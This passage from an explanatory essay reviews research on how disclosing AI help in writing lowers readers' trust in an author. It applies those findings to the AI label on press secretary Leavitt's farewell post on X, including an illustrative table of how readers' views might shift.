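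Readers' opinions of an author also depend on how much they are told AI contributed. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, gave 261 people in Japan texts of about 20 sentences and asked them to rate the author. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences concerned and asked for new ratings. AI had actually written all the texts. The higher the stated percentage, the more the ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell.

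Ratings fell most for personal messages. As a group, a thank-you letter, an email to an old friend and a note to a friend in hospital lost about half a point more per question on caring and likability, on a seven-point scale, than factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry. Trust in a group of persuasive texts, which included a campaign speech and an apology, fell no more than trust in the factual texts. However, the researchers did not report a separate result for the speech, and one participant objected to an apology in which AI had supposedly handled only 10% of the text.

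Of the 183 comments that described the AI help as appropriate, about two-thirds were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Comments about laziness or lack of effort came mostly from people who had seen a share of 50% or more. The percentages do not separate editing from drafting, since "generated or edited" covers both. Asking for a second rating right after the disclosure probably exaggerated the effect, because it made the purpose of the question obvious.

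Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,100 professionals about managers' emails. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that AI could make the emails more professional, but managers who used a medium or high level of AI help for routine messages risked their employees' trust. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* adds that people tended to see AI as a helpful tool when they used it themselves, but as a reason to doubt a supervisor's sincerity when the supervisor used it. A press secretary addressing the public is in a position more like the supervisor's.

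Some people welcome AI help in a personal message. Most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) thought that someone who consulted AI about how to communicate with them was making a real effort. One was close to tears when she discovered her mother had done so. A few called it insincere, although all of them had used AI for such advice themselves. The mother was trying to get closer to one person, and a farewell to millions can't do that in the same way.

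How people find out about the AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which an AI notice at the start of a public health message made the message less credible, and people remembered 17% less of it. The organisation behind the message kept its credibility, but people trusted it much less when they learned about the AI only afterwards. If Leavitt's office set the label by hand, it made the safer choice for her reputation.

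### Politicians and partisan readers

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, found that 73.7% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI use in their messages. If they learned that a campaign had written its materials with AI, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11% said they would be more likely, and 44.3% said it would make no difference. On these answers, a campaign would lose support by disclosing its AI use, even though most respondents want disclosure.

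People who disapprove of political AI use in a survey may not think less of a party they know for using it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) also found disapproval, with 55% of responses calling the use of AI for campaign writing a violation of norms. They then told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents that one party's candidates had used AI to deceive voters, a much worse offence than polishing a statement. Participants disapproved, but the party's ratings did not fall significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents. The experiment measured opinions of parties, so it does not show whether a named politician would seem less sincere. Sincerity may matter more for a person, since *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research showing that citizens value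 authenticity in politicians above competence and integrity.

A label can still hurt a political message while people are looking at it. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test with a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. Approval fell sharply as soon as an AI disclaimer appeared on screen, even in the version made without AI. The alarm about disclaimers deserves some caution, because the research involved the foundation of a political consultants' trade association whose members have an interest in looser disclosure rules. Many viewers missed the disclaimer when it was in small type. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study also overlooked the label on the post they saw, and X's label is a small line under Leavitt's long post.

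Politicians can even benefit from AI help when the alternative is worse. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes 2023 experiments in which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared different replies to constituents' letters, with and without disclosure of AI. The Living Library reports that people trusted AI-assisted replies more than standard form letters, particularly when a human was involved. Form letters are a low standard for comparison because they ignore what the constituent wrote. People would compare an AI-written farewell with one in Leavitt's own words, which is a much higher standard.

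### A farewell with an unexplained label

The findings on warmth apply best to the parts of Leavitt's post in which she thanked Trump and wrote about her children needing her. Readers who thought AI had written those lines would probably see them as weaker evidence of gratitude or motherly feeling. Her attacks on the Democrats and the media are more like John's blaming message, and Khadpe and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a label to make her seem colder in those passages.

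These effects depend on readers connecting the label with the text. Altay and Gilardi's later label read "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence", and Nakano and colleagues highlighted individual sentences. X's label neither mentioned text nor marked particular sentences, so someone who thought it referred to a photograph might doubt the photograph and still believe Leavitt wrote every word. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask what people thought of the person who had posted a labelled picture, and *Unspectacular Feed* notes that researchers still know little about how to tie a disclosure to the altered part of an image. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about a label on her words than about one on her photographs.

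Leavitt also differs from John because most of her readers already had an opinion of her. Khadpe and colleagues' scores allow a rough illustration of how much this matters. A score of 0.75 means that people thought a warm person about three times as likely as a cold one to write the message, so reading it should triple the odds that the writer is warm. At 0.50, the odds stay as they were. If Leavitt's thanks worked like John's apology, the effect would depend heavily on the reader:

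| Reader | Chance that she is warm, before reading | After the post without a label | After the post with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Undecided | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponent | 5% | 14% | 5% |

With the label, she loses 25 points with the undecided reader, nine with the opponent and three with the supporter. The starting percentages are invented, and real opponents may treat the label as further proof of insincerity instead of merely ignoring her thanks. Even so, the people most likely to read a White House press secretary's farewell already admire or dislike her, and a label can change their opinions least.
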